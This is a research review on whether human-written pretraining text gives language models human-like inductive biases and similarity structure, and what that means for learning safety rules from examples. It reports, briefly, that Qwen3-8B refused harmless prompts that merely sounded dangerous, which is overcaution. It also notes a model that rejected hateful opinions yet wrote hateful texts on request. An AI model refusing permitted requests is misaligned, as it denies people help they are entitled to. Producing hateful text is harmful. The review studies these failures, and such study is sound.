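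A network has one set of weights, not a list of rules with a probability for each, and fine-tuning moves those weights step by step from where pretraining left them. The result depends on the size and number of the steps as well as on the examples, and the features that served as the "prior" can change during fine-tuning. Madasu and Srivastava (2022), in *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?*, acknowledge that they stretch the term "inductive bias" by applying it to pretraining, since it usually refers to a network's design or learning method.

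The analogy can be closer for other kinds of training, such as meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems. Griffiths and colleagues describe networks trained this way that come to encode Bayesian priors. They think language models' ability to learn a task from a few examples in a prompt can also be seen as meta-learning. Learning from a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but safety fine-tuning does, so it isn't clear how much of this applies to fine-tuning.

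### Gibberish, brackets and random words

Pretraining might also help for reasons that have little to do with human concepts. It could leave a network's weights in a state that makes any task easier to learn. Control experiments test this by removing human language from either the fine-tuning task or pretraining.

Rytting and Wingate (2021), in *Leveraging the Inductive Bias of Large Language Models for Abstract Textual Reasoning*, used the first kind. They fine-tuned T5, a pretrained model from Google, to track objects as they move between containers. In a typical problem, a bin contains a ball and a snake, a box contains a quilt, and someone moves the quilt to the bin. The model had to describe the final contents of both. The pretrained T5 did far better than the same network trained from scratch.

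Rytting and Wingate then replaced every word of the sentence templates with a fixed gibberish word, so that "The" became "Xrq" and "contains" became "sixnqkxb". They left the object names in English. The gibberish version has the same structure, so if knowing English didn't help, T5 should have learned both versions equally fast. The gibberish was harder for T5 to learn. The researchers call this "a bit of evidence", which seems about right. Models like T5 split unfamiliar strings into short fragments, so the gibberish may be harder only because it gives the model more pieces to process. Training an unpretrained network on both versions would show how much that matters.

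Another of their results suggests that whether words are familiar may matter more than whether they make sense in the sentence. They expected a model fine-tuned with nouns in the containers to do worse with verbs, as in "The bin contains a dethrone and a transpose". It gave exactly the right answer 86% of the time with verbs, compared with 78% for new nouns of the kind it had trained on. Its accuracy dropped to 44% with random strings of letters and digits, although a person would probably find the verbs stranger, since the strings look like serial numbers.

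Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, ran the second kind of control. They pretrained networks the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, each on a billion computer-generated symbols that followed simple rules. In one artificial language, every opening bracket had a matching closing bracket, and the pairs nested inside each other. In another, the pairs could cross. A third consisted of ten random symbols followed by the same ten again, over and over, and a fourth was random. They then trained each network separately on English, Japanese and Basque Wikipedia text, and measured how well it predicted new text in each language.

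In all three languages, crossing brackets were the best preparation, followed by nested brackets and repetition, with random symbols last. Letting 1% of the nested brackets cross noticeably improved the later predictions. Even random symbols were better preparation when a few were very common and most were rare, as with words in human languages, than when all were equally common.

A network can therefore get a bias that helps with human language from text that no human wrote. This counts against a broad version of claim (c), that only human text could supply any useful bias. But Papadimitriou and Jurafsky chose these patterns because linguists had found or proposed them in human languages, so human knowledge shaped the data. They also measured how well the networks predicted text and didn't make them choose between two rules, so their results don't show whether a network pretrained on brackets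 would pass Warstadt and Bowman's tests.

Madasu and Srivastava removed language from the final task too, testing networks on 19 problems such as recognising palindromes and finding the median of a list of numbers. Networks pretrained on English generally did better than networks without pretraining. So did networks pretrained on English with the words in each sentence shuffled, on Chinese, on computer code, and even on English words drawn at random. The advantage disappeared only when the "words" were random three-letter strings. Several columns in their main results table are identical in every row, which is probably a mistake, so the exact scores aren't reliable. But if the general pattern is right, much of what a network gains from pretraining on text doesn't depend on what the text means.

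### How much of the imported bias is human

Some of the structure in human language, such as links between distant symbols, repetition, and a mixture of common and rare items, clearly isn't unique to it, because computer programs can produce it too. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give more recent evidence that text contains a good deal of general structure. They tuned the activation functions of small language models, the curves that determine how each unit responds to its input, on one collection of text. They then froze the curves and built them into new models, so only 128 numbers carried over and everything else started from scratch.

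Curves tuned on ordinary English also improved models trained on computer code, and did about as well as the standard curves on mathematics. Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on English. When Teney and colleagues tuned curves on scrambled text, they did very poorly, so the curves tuned on ordinary English must have captured something about the order of the text as well as how often each word occurs. The experiment shows that a network's design can carry a bias from human text. It doesn't show that the bias is a human one, and 128 numbers are unlikely to contain a concept like cruelty.

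When a network ends up with the same preference as people, it seems to acquire it differently. People are thought to learn their language from between 10 million and 100 million words, while RoBERTa needed more than 1 billion before it began to favour grammatical rules. Griffiths and colleagues treat this need for more data as evidence that language models lack human-like inductive biases to begin with. The networks' tendency to favour rules based on title case fits that view. Pretraining can overcome such tendencies where the text gives enough evidence against them, but they may well persist where it doesn't.

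A network can learn from strings of brackets that distant symbols belong together, but it can't learn concepts such as harm or promise-breaking from them, because they contain no data about people or other creatures. Learning general structure first may help it form those concepts quickly once it has such data. The bracket experiments therefore weaken claim (c) for grammar but leave it largely open for safety rules.

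It is also uncertain how far the positive findings carry over to rules about harm. Warstadt and colleagues had planned a task about whether a sentence contains a pair of opposites, such as "little" and "big", but dropped it because only the standard RoBERTa could learn that feature, even from unambiguous examples. They expect features that depend on meaning and knowledge of the world to take more pretraining than grammatical ones, and harm depends heavily on both. Developers now train large models on trillions of words, which may be more than enough. Yet Qwen3-8B, a modern model, refused harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous, which looks a lot like following a surface rule instead of one about harm, although training on refusals would push almost any learner in that direction.

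A direct test would combine the two halves of this research by pretraining copies of one network on texts that differ in a single respect, such as whether they include passages discussing who got hurt and who was to blame. Researchers would then fine-tune every copy on the same examples of when to refuse, in which harmful requests always contain an alarming word and harmless ones never do. The test cases would include a question about killing weeds and a politely worded plan to make a neighbour's dog ill. If only the copies trained on the passages about blame answered the first and refused the second, that would be strong evidence for claim (b). If the other copies did equally well, those passages would not be needed to learn the intended rule, and researchers would next remove more of the human text to see when the refusals start to go wrong.

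## How a learner's sense of similarity decides what it learns from examples

An inductive bias can also be described in terms of similarity instead of rules. A learner can judge a new case by how much it resembles labeled cases, and its bias is then determined by what it counts as similar. This description is easier to test, because researchers can ask people how similar two things are and compare their answers with a model's.

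### Scoring a new case

Kernel regression is a simple method that works this way. It scores a new case by adding up the labels of the old cases, each weighted by similarity:

ŷ = K*ᵀK⁻¹y

Here y is the list of labels and ŷ is the predicted score. K* lists the similarities between the new case and each labelled case, and K is a table of the similarities among the labelled cases.

Suppose a developer labels a lie told for gain −1 and the return of a lost wallet +1. The learner sees nothing in common between the two, so K has no effect. The new case is a man who sells his car without mentioning that the brakes are faulty. A person might give this a similarity of 0.8 to the lie and 0.1 to the wallet, so the score is

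0.8 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+1) = −0.7

Another learner groups cases by wording. The description of the sale ends with the seller handing over the keys, much as the other story ends with someone handing over a wallet. This learner's similarities are 0.1 and 0.8, and its score is

0.1 × (−1) + 0.8 × (+1) = +0.7

The two learners give opposite verdicts from the same labels. Both reproduce the two labels, so testing them on the labelled cases wouldn't reveal the difference.

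K matters when the labelled cases are similar to each other. If the developer adds a second lie with a similarity of 0.9 to the first, simple addition would count almost the same evidence twice, and the two lies would contribute −1.6. K⁻¹ reduces this to −0.84, and even a thousand such lies would contribute only −0.89. Mistakes about K can also distort a score. If the first learner wrongly gave the lie and the wallet a similarity of 0.5, its score for the car sale would double to −1.4, but the verdict would still be right.

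The earlier calculation with signals for harm and alarming words fits the same pattern if we measure similarity by multiplying each pair of matching signals and adding the results.

The formula sometimes also describes the fine-tuning of a real network well. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) derived their measure of similarity from the network itself, counting two inputs as similar if small weight changes that alter the network's answer to one also alter its answer to the other. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 14 language tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per label, and compared the results with kernel regression. The formula consistently did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 tasks. On eight of those, fine-tuning also behaved like kernel regression during training, which requires the network's similarities to stay roughly fixed.

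The match depended on phrasing each task as a natural fill-in-the-blank sentence. One of the failed tasks, sorting questions by type, used only a colon as its prompt. The theory suggests that a network needs to change little when pretraining has already made it fairly good at a task. This could well apply to recognising harmful requests, but it may not hold for long fine-tuning or reward training.

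### Learning values with borrowed similarities

If similarity determines what a learner concludes, a learner whose sense of similarity matches people's should learn human values from fewer examples and with fewer bad mistakes. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this prediction in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They measured representational alignment as the rank correlation between two learners' similarity ratings for the same pairs of items, where 1 means both learners rank the pairs in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

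They began with some algebra. If two sets of similarities have the same spread, σ, and a correlation of ρ, the typical gap between matching entries is σ√(2(1 − ρ)), which grows as alignment falls. To see what such a gap does to a prediction, they considered two labelled cases and one new case that is equally similar to both. If that similarity is g, and the labelled cases have a similarity of p to each other, the formula reduces to

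ŷ = g(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

An error in g, the similarity in K* between a new case and the old ones, changes the prediction in direct proportion to the error's size. An error of the same size in p, the similarity in K between the old cases, changes it g/(1 + p′) times as much, where p′ is the learner's mistaken value of p. If g is 0.5 and p′ is 0.25, the error in p has 40% of the effect. So the theory predicts that mistakes about how new cases relate to old ones matter more than mistakes about how the old ones relate to each other.

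However, this simplified algebra cannot reproduce the mistake in the car example, where the learner puts a new case on the wrong side. If one label is −1 and the other +1, y₁ + y₂ is zero, so the prediction is zero whatever the similarities are.

The experiments don't depend on that assumption. In the first set, Wynn and colleagues simulated learners that chose repeatedly among 50 actions with made-up moral scores. At each step a learner saw ten of the actions, picked one and received a reward close to that action's score. The researchers distorted the learner's sense of similarity by replacing some of the scores it was based on with random numbers. Over more than 2,300 runs with three kinds of learner, alignment correlated with average reward at between 0.65 and 0.75, and with the number of immoral actions at between −0.70 and −0.80.

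A bad sense of similarity can be worse than none. Below a certain level of alignment, the learners that used similarities did worse than a standard method that learns about each action separately, because they carried lessons over to the wrong actions. But the uncorrupted similarities came directly from the moral scores, so the best-aligned learners had been given most of the answer in advance.

The second set of experiments used human judgments and is more informative. Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or asking a police officer for directions. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were, without being told to think about morality. Another 200 people each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, with 20 people per scale.

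The learners took their similarities from 20 language models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and the researchers calculated similarity from the distance between the lists. The other four were GPT models, and the researchers asked them how related two actions were. Each learner had 1,000 steps of feedback on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further learning. The table gives the correlation between alignment and average reward on those unseen actions.

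| Scale | Alignment on all pairs | Among labelled actions (K) | Between labelled and new actions (K*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
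| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

On nine of the ten scales, learners did better on new actions when their sense of similarity was closer to people's, and K* was the better predictor, as the theory predicts. The exception was difficulty, where Wynn and colleagues found no significant benefit. They suspect that an action's difficulty varies too much from person to person. Another possibility is that people don't pay much attention to difficulty when they judge how similar two actions are. If so, sharing people's overall sense of similarity helps a system learn only the values that affect those judgments.

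The smaller correlations deserve some caution. Wynn and colleagues report very small p-values even for correlations near 0.13, which isn't possible with 20 data points, so they seem to have counted each of the 100 runs per model separately. The large correlations for morality and integrity would still be significant if the runs weren't counted separately, but the overall correlation for enjoyability probably wouldn't.

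During learning, better-aligned learners chose slightly more actions that people had rated below 50 on morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. According to Wynn and colleagues, these actions were mostly rated just under 50, and the same learners chose far fewer of the very bad ones.

A correlation across models might reflect general quality, since a better language model could be both more human-like and more useful for other reasons. Two further experiments address this. In one, the researchers gradually blended each model's similarities with the human ones, and performance improved for every model. In the other, they compared the human similarities with a deliberately arbitrary alternative, which treated two actions as similar if their descriptions had similar character counts. They also added an arbitrary reward, the length of the description.

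| Similarities | Reward | Average while learning | Average on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Length | Morality | 44.1 | 51.6 |
| Human | Length | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 44.3 |

When the reward was morality, the learner that grouped actions by length made about 438 bad choices in 1,000 on new actions, compared with 18 for the learner with human similarities. When the reward was length, the length-based learner did better during learning, but the learner with human similarities did slightly better on new actions. Wynn and colleagues explain that the length-based learner was very sensitive to how the actions were split in half, and that it usually does at least as well as the other. That is plausible, but it makes the control weaker than it first appears.

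These experiments support the thesis's claim that a human-like bias helps a learner extend moral examples correctly. They show much less about where such a bias comes from. All 20 models had learned from human text, yet their alignment with people ranged from only 0.06 to 0.40, so human text evidently doesn't guarantee a human sense of similarity. The length-based learner is also a poor stand-in for an alien learner with wide experience of the world, because it considers only the length of an action's description.

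The set-up also differs from real safety training, which limits the conclusions. The similarities each learner used were fixed, whereas fine-tuning can change a model's representations. Each action had a single score, averaged over English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the experiment couldn't represent moral disagreement. All the actions came from the justice section of one collection, and the newest model was GPT-4o, from 2024.

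Wynn and colleagues also tried a more realistic version, in which nine chat models saw a list of past actions and rewards in a prompt and chose the next action themselves. Most averaged less than one immoral action per run. Alignment still predicted reward, but the correlation was only 0.1. The models had presumably learned so much about morality during training that the examples added little.

### Why less human-like learners sometimes do better

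In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that the relation between human-likeness and learning should be U-shaped, with the worst results at intermediate levels of human-likeness.

Their argument treats teaching as sending messages over a noisy line. A teacher tells a student where a new object belongs by answering questions such as "is it closer to a dog than to a fish?" The student interprets each answer using its own similarities, which disagree with the teacher's on a fraction ε of such questions. The information that gets through per answer, in bits, is

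C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

If the student and teacher never disagree, each answer carries one bit. At 10% disagreement it carries 0.53 bits, so the student needs almost twice as many answers, and at 25% it needs more than five times as many. At 50% the answers are useless. Above 50% they become useful again, because a student that knows it usually disagrees with the teacher can reverse every answer. At 90% disagreement, the reversed answers are right 90% of the time.

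Suppose the developer swapped the labels for the learner that grouped by wording, marking the lie +1 and the wallet −1. The learner would then score the car sale −0.7, as a person would, but it would also approve of the lie. Reversing the labels helps only if the learner is consistently backwards and somebody knows it. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) simulated students that copy the label of the most similar example and can't reverse anything. It found that closer alignment was always better, as long as the teacher didn't make too many errors.

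Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested their prediction on 491 image-recognition models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They gave each model between one and 80 labelled pictures of each of 100 kinds of object, then tested it on other pictures. The models whose sense of similarity was most human-like learned best, and the least human-like did better than those in the middle. The pattern also appeared when models had to recognise familiar objects in paintings, toys and statues. The five most human-like models were right 62% of the time, the five nearest the average 39%, and the five least human-like 51%.

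This result has the predicted shape, but perhaps for a different reason. The theory predicts the low point at 50% disagreement with people, but the test measured how far each model was from the average model. There is no evidence that the least aligned models judged similarity in the opposite way to people. Many of them may have had good features that people don't share. All the models in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples.

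To learn a category, a learner needs to place its members close together and everything else further away. *Analyzing Text Representations by Measuring Task Alignment* (2023) supports this for text. It found that the better a representation's groupings fitted a task's labels, the better a classifier learned the task from 100 to 1,000 examples. The learner's whole pattern of similarities doesn't have to match people's. For example, a model could represent wolves as more like bears than like dogs and still keep all three apart.

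For objects, human-like similarity looks helpful but not necessary, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths read their results the same way. That counts against claim (c), at least as a general claim about learning from examples. Alignment with human similarity judgments predicted only about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example, and less when the pictures looked unlike those people had rated. Harm may be different from objects. Any learner that looks closely can tell dogs from fish by their anatomy, but it's less obvious what would lead a learner that doesn't share human concerns to group a concealed brake fault with a lie.

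### Changing what a model finds similar

Researchers can also make a model's sense of similarity more human-like and see whether it learns differently. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) did this with image models. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruit because of texture, colour or background. After training on simulated human similarity judgments, it placed lizards near other animals, so a single picture of a lizard became a better example of "animal". Across several models and ten sets of images, accuracy after one example per category improved in 32 of 40 comparisons.

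A network can learn more accurately, and match people's similarity ratings more closely, without becoming more like people in how it generalises from examples. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, asked people to work out which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each of 120 pictured gifts, based on a hidden rule such as one dinosaur liking metal things. The researchers then gave 86 networks' representations to simple learners and measured how well the learners predicted people's choices, including their mistakes. Three methods of making networks more human-like didn't consistently improve these predictions, although two of them raised accuracy on average.

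Two papers from autumn 2026 return to language models and avoid the problem of fixed representations. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) describes training a model so that the similarities between its representations of actions follow the same order as the similarities between people's moral ratings of those actions on ten dimensions. The model gets no sample answers or rewards for good behaviour, yet the paper reports safety that generalizes. This is a much closer test of the idea than a kernel with 50 actions. But like the uncorrupted similarities in Wynn and colleagues' simulations, the training signal comes from moral ratings, so the model may be learning people's moral judgments as well as which actions they consider similar.

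*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines how similar values are within a model, rather than how similar people think they are. The researchers trained several models on one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed on many others. The similarity between a model's internal activity when it applied one value and when it applied another helped predict how training on the first would affect the second. Before training a model to be honest, a developer might use this to find out which other values the training is likely to affect, including some that people would never connect with honesty.

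## How closely language models' concepts match people's

The 20 language models that Wynn and colleagues tested agreed only loosely with people about which actions are similar. Agreement looks closer for everyday objects, which researchers have studied much more thoroughly. These studies compare concept geometry, the pattern of similarities and distances among concepts in a person's judgments or a model's representations. If claim (b) is right, a model trained on human text should have a geometry fairly close to people's, at least for the concepts that safety rules use.

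### Finding the odd one out

Psychologists can use the odd-one-out task to measure how similar people find different objects. It avoids a problem with rating similarity from 1 to 10, which is that one person's 4 may be another person's 7. In an example from *VICE* (2022), a person sees a suit, a flamingo and a car and picks the two that are most alike, leaving the third as the odd one out. The third object also provides context for the comparison. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

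The standard collection for this work, called THINGS, has 1,854 objects, which make about 1.06 billion possible triplets. Nobody can ask about all of them, so researchers ask about a small fraction and fit a model that predicts the rest. The model gives each object a list of numbers, one for each dimension, and none of the numbers can be negative. To find the similarity of two objects, it multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the results. The probability that someone picks objects i and j as the most similar pair, leaving out k, is then

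P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "man-made" and "colourful". The suit has the numbers (2, 0), the flamingo (0, 2) and the car (1.5, 1). The similarity is 3 between the suit and the car, 2 between the flamingo and the car, and 0 between the suit and the flamingo. The formula gives a 71% chance that a person leaves out the flamingo, 26% that they leave out the suit, and less than 4% that they leave out the car.

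The numbers start out random, so the dimensions mean nothing at first. The fitting procedure adjusts the numbers step by step to make people's actual answers more probable. It also penalises large numbers, which pushes most of them to zero and leaves each object with only a few dimensions that matter. Researchers then name each dimension, for example "animal-related", by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

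### Comparing two tables of similarities

A person's judgments and a network's internal activity come in different forms, and there is no reason to expect any particular number in a network's representation to correspond to anything in a person's head. Representational similarity analysis therefore compares only the relations among items. Researchers choose a set of items and make two tables of the similarities between every pair, one for the person and one for the model. They list the entries of both tables in the same order, including each pair only once, and calculate the correlation between the two lists. With 48 objects, each list has 1,128 entries.

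If pasta is more similar to noodles than to roses in both tables, the correlation between the tables rises, whatever numbers the two learners use to encode pasta. Wynn and colleagues' figures for representational alignment are correlations of this kind. Each figure summarises all the pairs in a single number and gives them equal weight.

### What 4.7 million judgments showed

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. An earlier project had collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments from 12,340 people, and Du and colleagues gave two models the same triplets of objects. GPT-3.5 read a short description of each object, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision saw pictures, as the people had. Du and colleagues then fitted dimensions to each set of answers. They kept 66 for each model because the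 human data had given 66 and more dimensions added little.

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices that the 66 dimensions predict | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Ceiling for such predictions | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects that the dimensions sort into the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

Guessing would get a third of the choices and about a tenth of the categories right. Because answers to the same triplet vary, even a perfect account of people's concepts could predict only about 67% of their individual choices.

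The first two rows show how well 66 numbers per object summarise each system's own answers. A model whose concepts were consistent but nothing like ours would do just as well. Du and colleagues compared two smaller open models directly with people, using 48 of the objects. The similarity table from Llama 3.1's answers correlated with the human table at 0.51, and the table from Qwen2-VL, which saw pictures, at 0.70. A correlation of 0.70 means one table accounts for about half the variation in the other.

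People, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all had dimensions for animals, food, transport and electronics. Only people had separate dimensions for red, white and black, or for tubular and spherical things. The models had narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock, where people seem to have used broader ones. Some of these differences probably come from the test, since a general description of a fire engine may not mention that the one in the picture is red. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also found that a larger Llama model diverged from people on visual dimensions.

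Du and colleagues report that the models' dimensions also help predict activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. But the people in the scanner saw other pictures, and the researchers used CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, to estimate where each picture fell on each dimension. Some of the match with the brain may therefore be due to CLIP.

### Which models come closest

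Models newer and larger than GPT-3.5 and the first Gemini might be closer to people. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested this on 77 open models in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 of the THINGS objects, in the form "Which item is most similar to a lion: a banjo or a car?" The researchers turned each model's answers into a map with 30 dimensions, then rotated, shifted and rescaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible. Their score is the share of the variation in the human map that the fitted map reproduces.

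Larger models and models trained on more text scored higher, but when Studdiford and colleagues considered all the factors together, neither the number of parameters nor the amount of text made a significant difference of its own. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. Wider internal layers and the ability to read longer inputs also helped. The pattern was similar for 213 emotion words.

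The result for instruction tuning seems to conflict with the thesis that the human bias comes from pretraining, but it has at least two possible explanations. Instruction tuning may move a model's concepts closer to people's, because it uses examples that people wrote or chose. Or it may only make the model better at answering the question, so that its answers reveal a geometry it already had. A model that has only been pretrained may continue the text without answering. Scores on a test of following instructions correlated with the match to people at 0.68, which fits the second explanation, but both could be true.

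Two other comparisons suggest that the match doesn't require much intelligence. GPT-5.4 was less human-like on this measure than some open models with much lower scores on standard tests. FastText, an older and far smaller method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, did notably well. This supports part of (b), since quite simple methods can apparently recover much of human concept geometry from human text. FastText's result also shows that a system can place "lion" near "tiger", and so do well on this measure, without being able to understand a request or decide whether to refuse it.

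Studdiford and colleagues couldn't test the effect of the training text's content, which matters most to the thesis, because most developers don't document it well enough. Their results are also correlations across models that differ in many ways. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* describes a more controlled comparison between image networks with the same architecture, training pictures and random starting point. One was trained to predict category labels, and the other to predict a language model's representations. The second matched people's similarity judgments better. The training target must have made the difference, probably because category labels don't indicate that a dog is more like a wolf than a lorry, while a language model's representations preserve such relations. But people also choose category labels, so the experiment compares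 two kinds of human information and doesn't show what a network would learn without either.

### What a model answers and what goes on inside it

So far, most of these maps come from models' answers. Researchers can also take a map directly from a network's internal activity, or hidden states, which doesn't require the network to process a question. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* does this for image networks by comparing their activity for three objects and treating the pair with the most similar activity as the network's choice.

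A model's answers and its hidden states can give considerably different maps of its concepts. In Du and colleagues' tests, the tables drawn from these two sources correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and only 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's answers were also much closer to people's judgments than its hidden states were (0.70 against 0.42). However, the hidden states came from the part of Qwen2-VL that processes images, while the answers came from the whole model, including the part trained on text, so this gap doesn't establish that the model as a whole represents concepts less like people do than its answers suggest. For Llama, where the researchers used hidden states from the language network itself, the two figures were almost the same (0.51 and 0.49).

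How researchers question a model also affects how closely its answers reflect its hidden states. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 5,000 nouns using two tasks. In one, a model was given a word with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. In the other, it was given a word alone and produced five associations. Word similarities calculated from the first task matched those in the hidden states much more closely, and they helped predict hidden-state similarities for words the researchers had held back. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the data, because free associations range over so many words that the lists for two nouns often have little in common.

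*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared maps of the same 30 items from different tasks, including listing features and judging triplets. People's maps were consistent across tasks, but those of the language models of the time were not. This inconsistency could mean that a model has no stable concepts, or that some tasks measure them poorly. Either would be a problem if it extended to concepts like harm, because a safety rule has to work in every kind of task.

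A model's representations also change from layer to layer. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave four open models short prompts about colours, musical notes, tastes and emotions. The colours appeared only as codes, as in "The description of color given as #9B081A". At each layer, they measured the distances between the model's representations and compared them with human similarity judgments. The early layers showed little order. In the middle layers, the colours formed a rough circle like the colour wheel, and the notes formed an arc from low to high. Both patterns weakened towards the final layers.

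Emotions kept their human-like arrangement through more layers than colours did. Tastes had roughly the right overall layout, but the match for individual pairs was weak. Singh and Chopra suggest that the later layers become specialised for producing the next word. The information may still be there in another form, but a human-like pattern in layer 15 doesn't guarantee that the model's output depends on it. Because the pattern fades in later layers, the final layer, which Du and colleagues used for Llama, is a questionable place to look for human concepts.

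### Where the match is weakest

Language models learn about smells and movements from what people write about them, and their concepts match people's less closely in these areas than in more abstract ones. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. Some scales were fairly abstract, such as how good or bad and how exciting a thing is. Others measured how much people experience it through each sense, or through actions with each part of the body.

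Because people disagree with one another, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model differed more from an individual person than two people differed from each other. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the abstract scales, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on bodily actions. All six of those sense and action results came from GPT-4. How closely models match people therefore depends heavily on which aspect of a concept researchers ask about.

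The abstract scales are probably more important for safety. On the scale for how good or bad things are, GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's average ratings, and all four models agreed with individual raters more closely than the raters agreed with one another. Bodily experience may still matter, because knowing what harm is like includes knowing how it feels. On sensations from inside the body, GPT-4 came close to the human level of agreement, but the other three models were far below it. A model may not need bodily experience to learn which acts hurt people, since people often write about what hurts them.

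Xu and colleagues also ran a representational similarity analysis, combining the scales within each group. None of the average correlations with individual people was above 0.45. Part of the drop from 0.90 is due to comparing models with single people, whose ratings are noisier than an average. But comparing similarities between words is also a harder test, because small errors on several scales can add up to put a word next to the wrong neighbours. A model can therefore match people's ratings well on each scale and still get the similarities wrong, and according to the kernel formula, those similarities determine how a label spreads to new cases.

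It is still unclear whether training on images brings a model's concepts closer to people's. GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales that people associate with vision, and this association explained about 70% of the variation in the improvement. For the two Google models, the figure was 26%. Studdiford and colleagues found no benefit from training on images, but their sample included few models trained that way. GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so neither result is decisive.

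Even where a model and a person group things alike, they may keep different amounts of detail. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between compression and meaning. For example, someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near the playground may remember only a big scary dog near some children, which is efficient and keeps what the listener is likely to need. The paper measures how models and people make this trade-off, but describes its measures as a proxy that leaves out much of human abstraction.

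The trade-off matters for safety because a rule can depend on a detail that looks minor. An efficient summary of everyday events could place "He borrowed her car" and "he took her car" very close together, since both are about a man driving someone else's car. A learner that drops the difference loses the information a rule about consent would need, even though its concepts of cars, people and journeys might still match people's.

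### From objects to safety rules

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the human dimensions for objects, including "metallic or artificial", "food-related", "textile", "circular or round" and "weapon-related or danger-related". The last seems relevant to safety, but it describes objects, while most safety rules are about what someone does with an object, for what purpose, and whether the people affected agreed. For example, someone can use the same kitchen knife to cook or to commit murder. A model could match people on every object in THINGS without having learned anything about the difference between such uses.

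Emotion words gave similar results, so the match is less likely to be peculiar to objects. But these results concern words like "guilt", not cases that someone has to judge. The closest evidence on such cases is Wynn and colleagues' work on actions, where the match was loose.

People also judge similarity in more than one way, so there is no single human standard for a model to match. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes an experiment in which people were asked to judge triplets of objects by appearance, by what they are for, or by where they would be found together. None of these is the kind of similarity a safety rule depends on. A general map of similarities can't show whether a model would identify the relevant kind from a set of example refusals.

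A high average can also hide a serious error. For example, a model's similarities might match people's perfectly for 99 of 100 actions but be random for the remaining one, selling a car without mentioning its faulty brakes. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs of actions, or 2%, would be wrong, so the correlation with people would still be about 0.98 (assuming that the random values have the same average and spread as the rest). Yet the model's similarities would not indicate whether the sale is more like a lie or more like returning a lost wallet, so its verdict on the sale would depend on chance.

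Errors may be concentrated in the cases that are hard for a safety rule. Studdiford and colleagues found that models matched people better on concrete objects and typical members of a category, and worse on words with several meanings. The hard cases are usually abstract and untypical, such as a bluff in a card game or a true statement meant to mislead. A correlation based mostly on lions, banjos and cars would overstate how well models match people on these cases.

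A model may also describe two things as similar without relying on that similarity when it decides whether to refuse. Human text contains many statements about what resembles what, and a model could learn to repeat them. Bianchi and colleagues' model showed a similar inconsistency when it rejected hateful opinions but wrote hateful texts on request. Examining hidden states doesn't fully solve the problem, because a pattern that researchers find in a layer may not affect what the model does. Demircan and colleagues' work with images gives another reason for caution, because making networks' similarity judgments more human-like didn't reliably make them generalise as people do.

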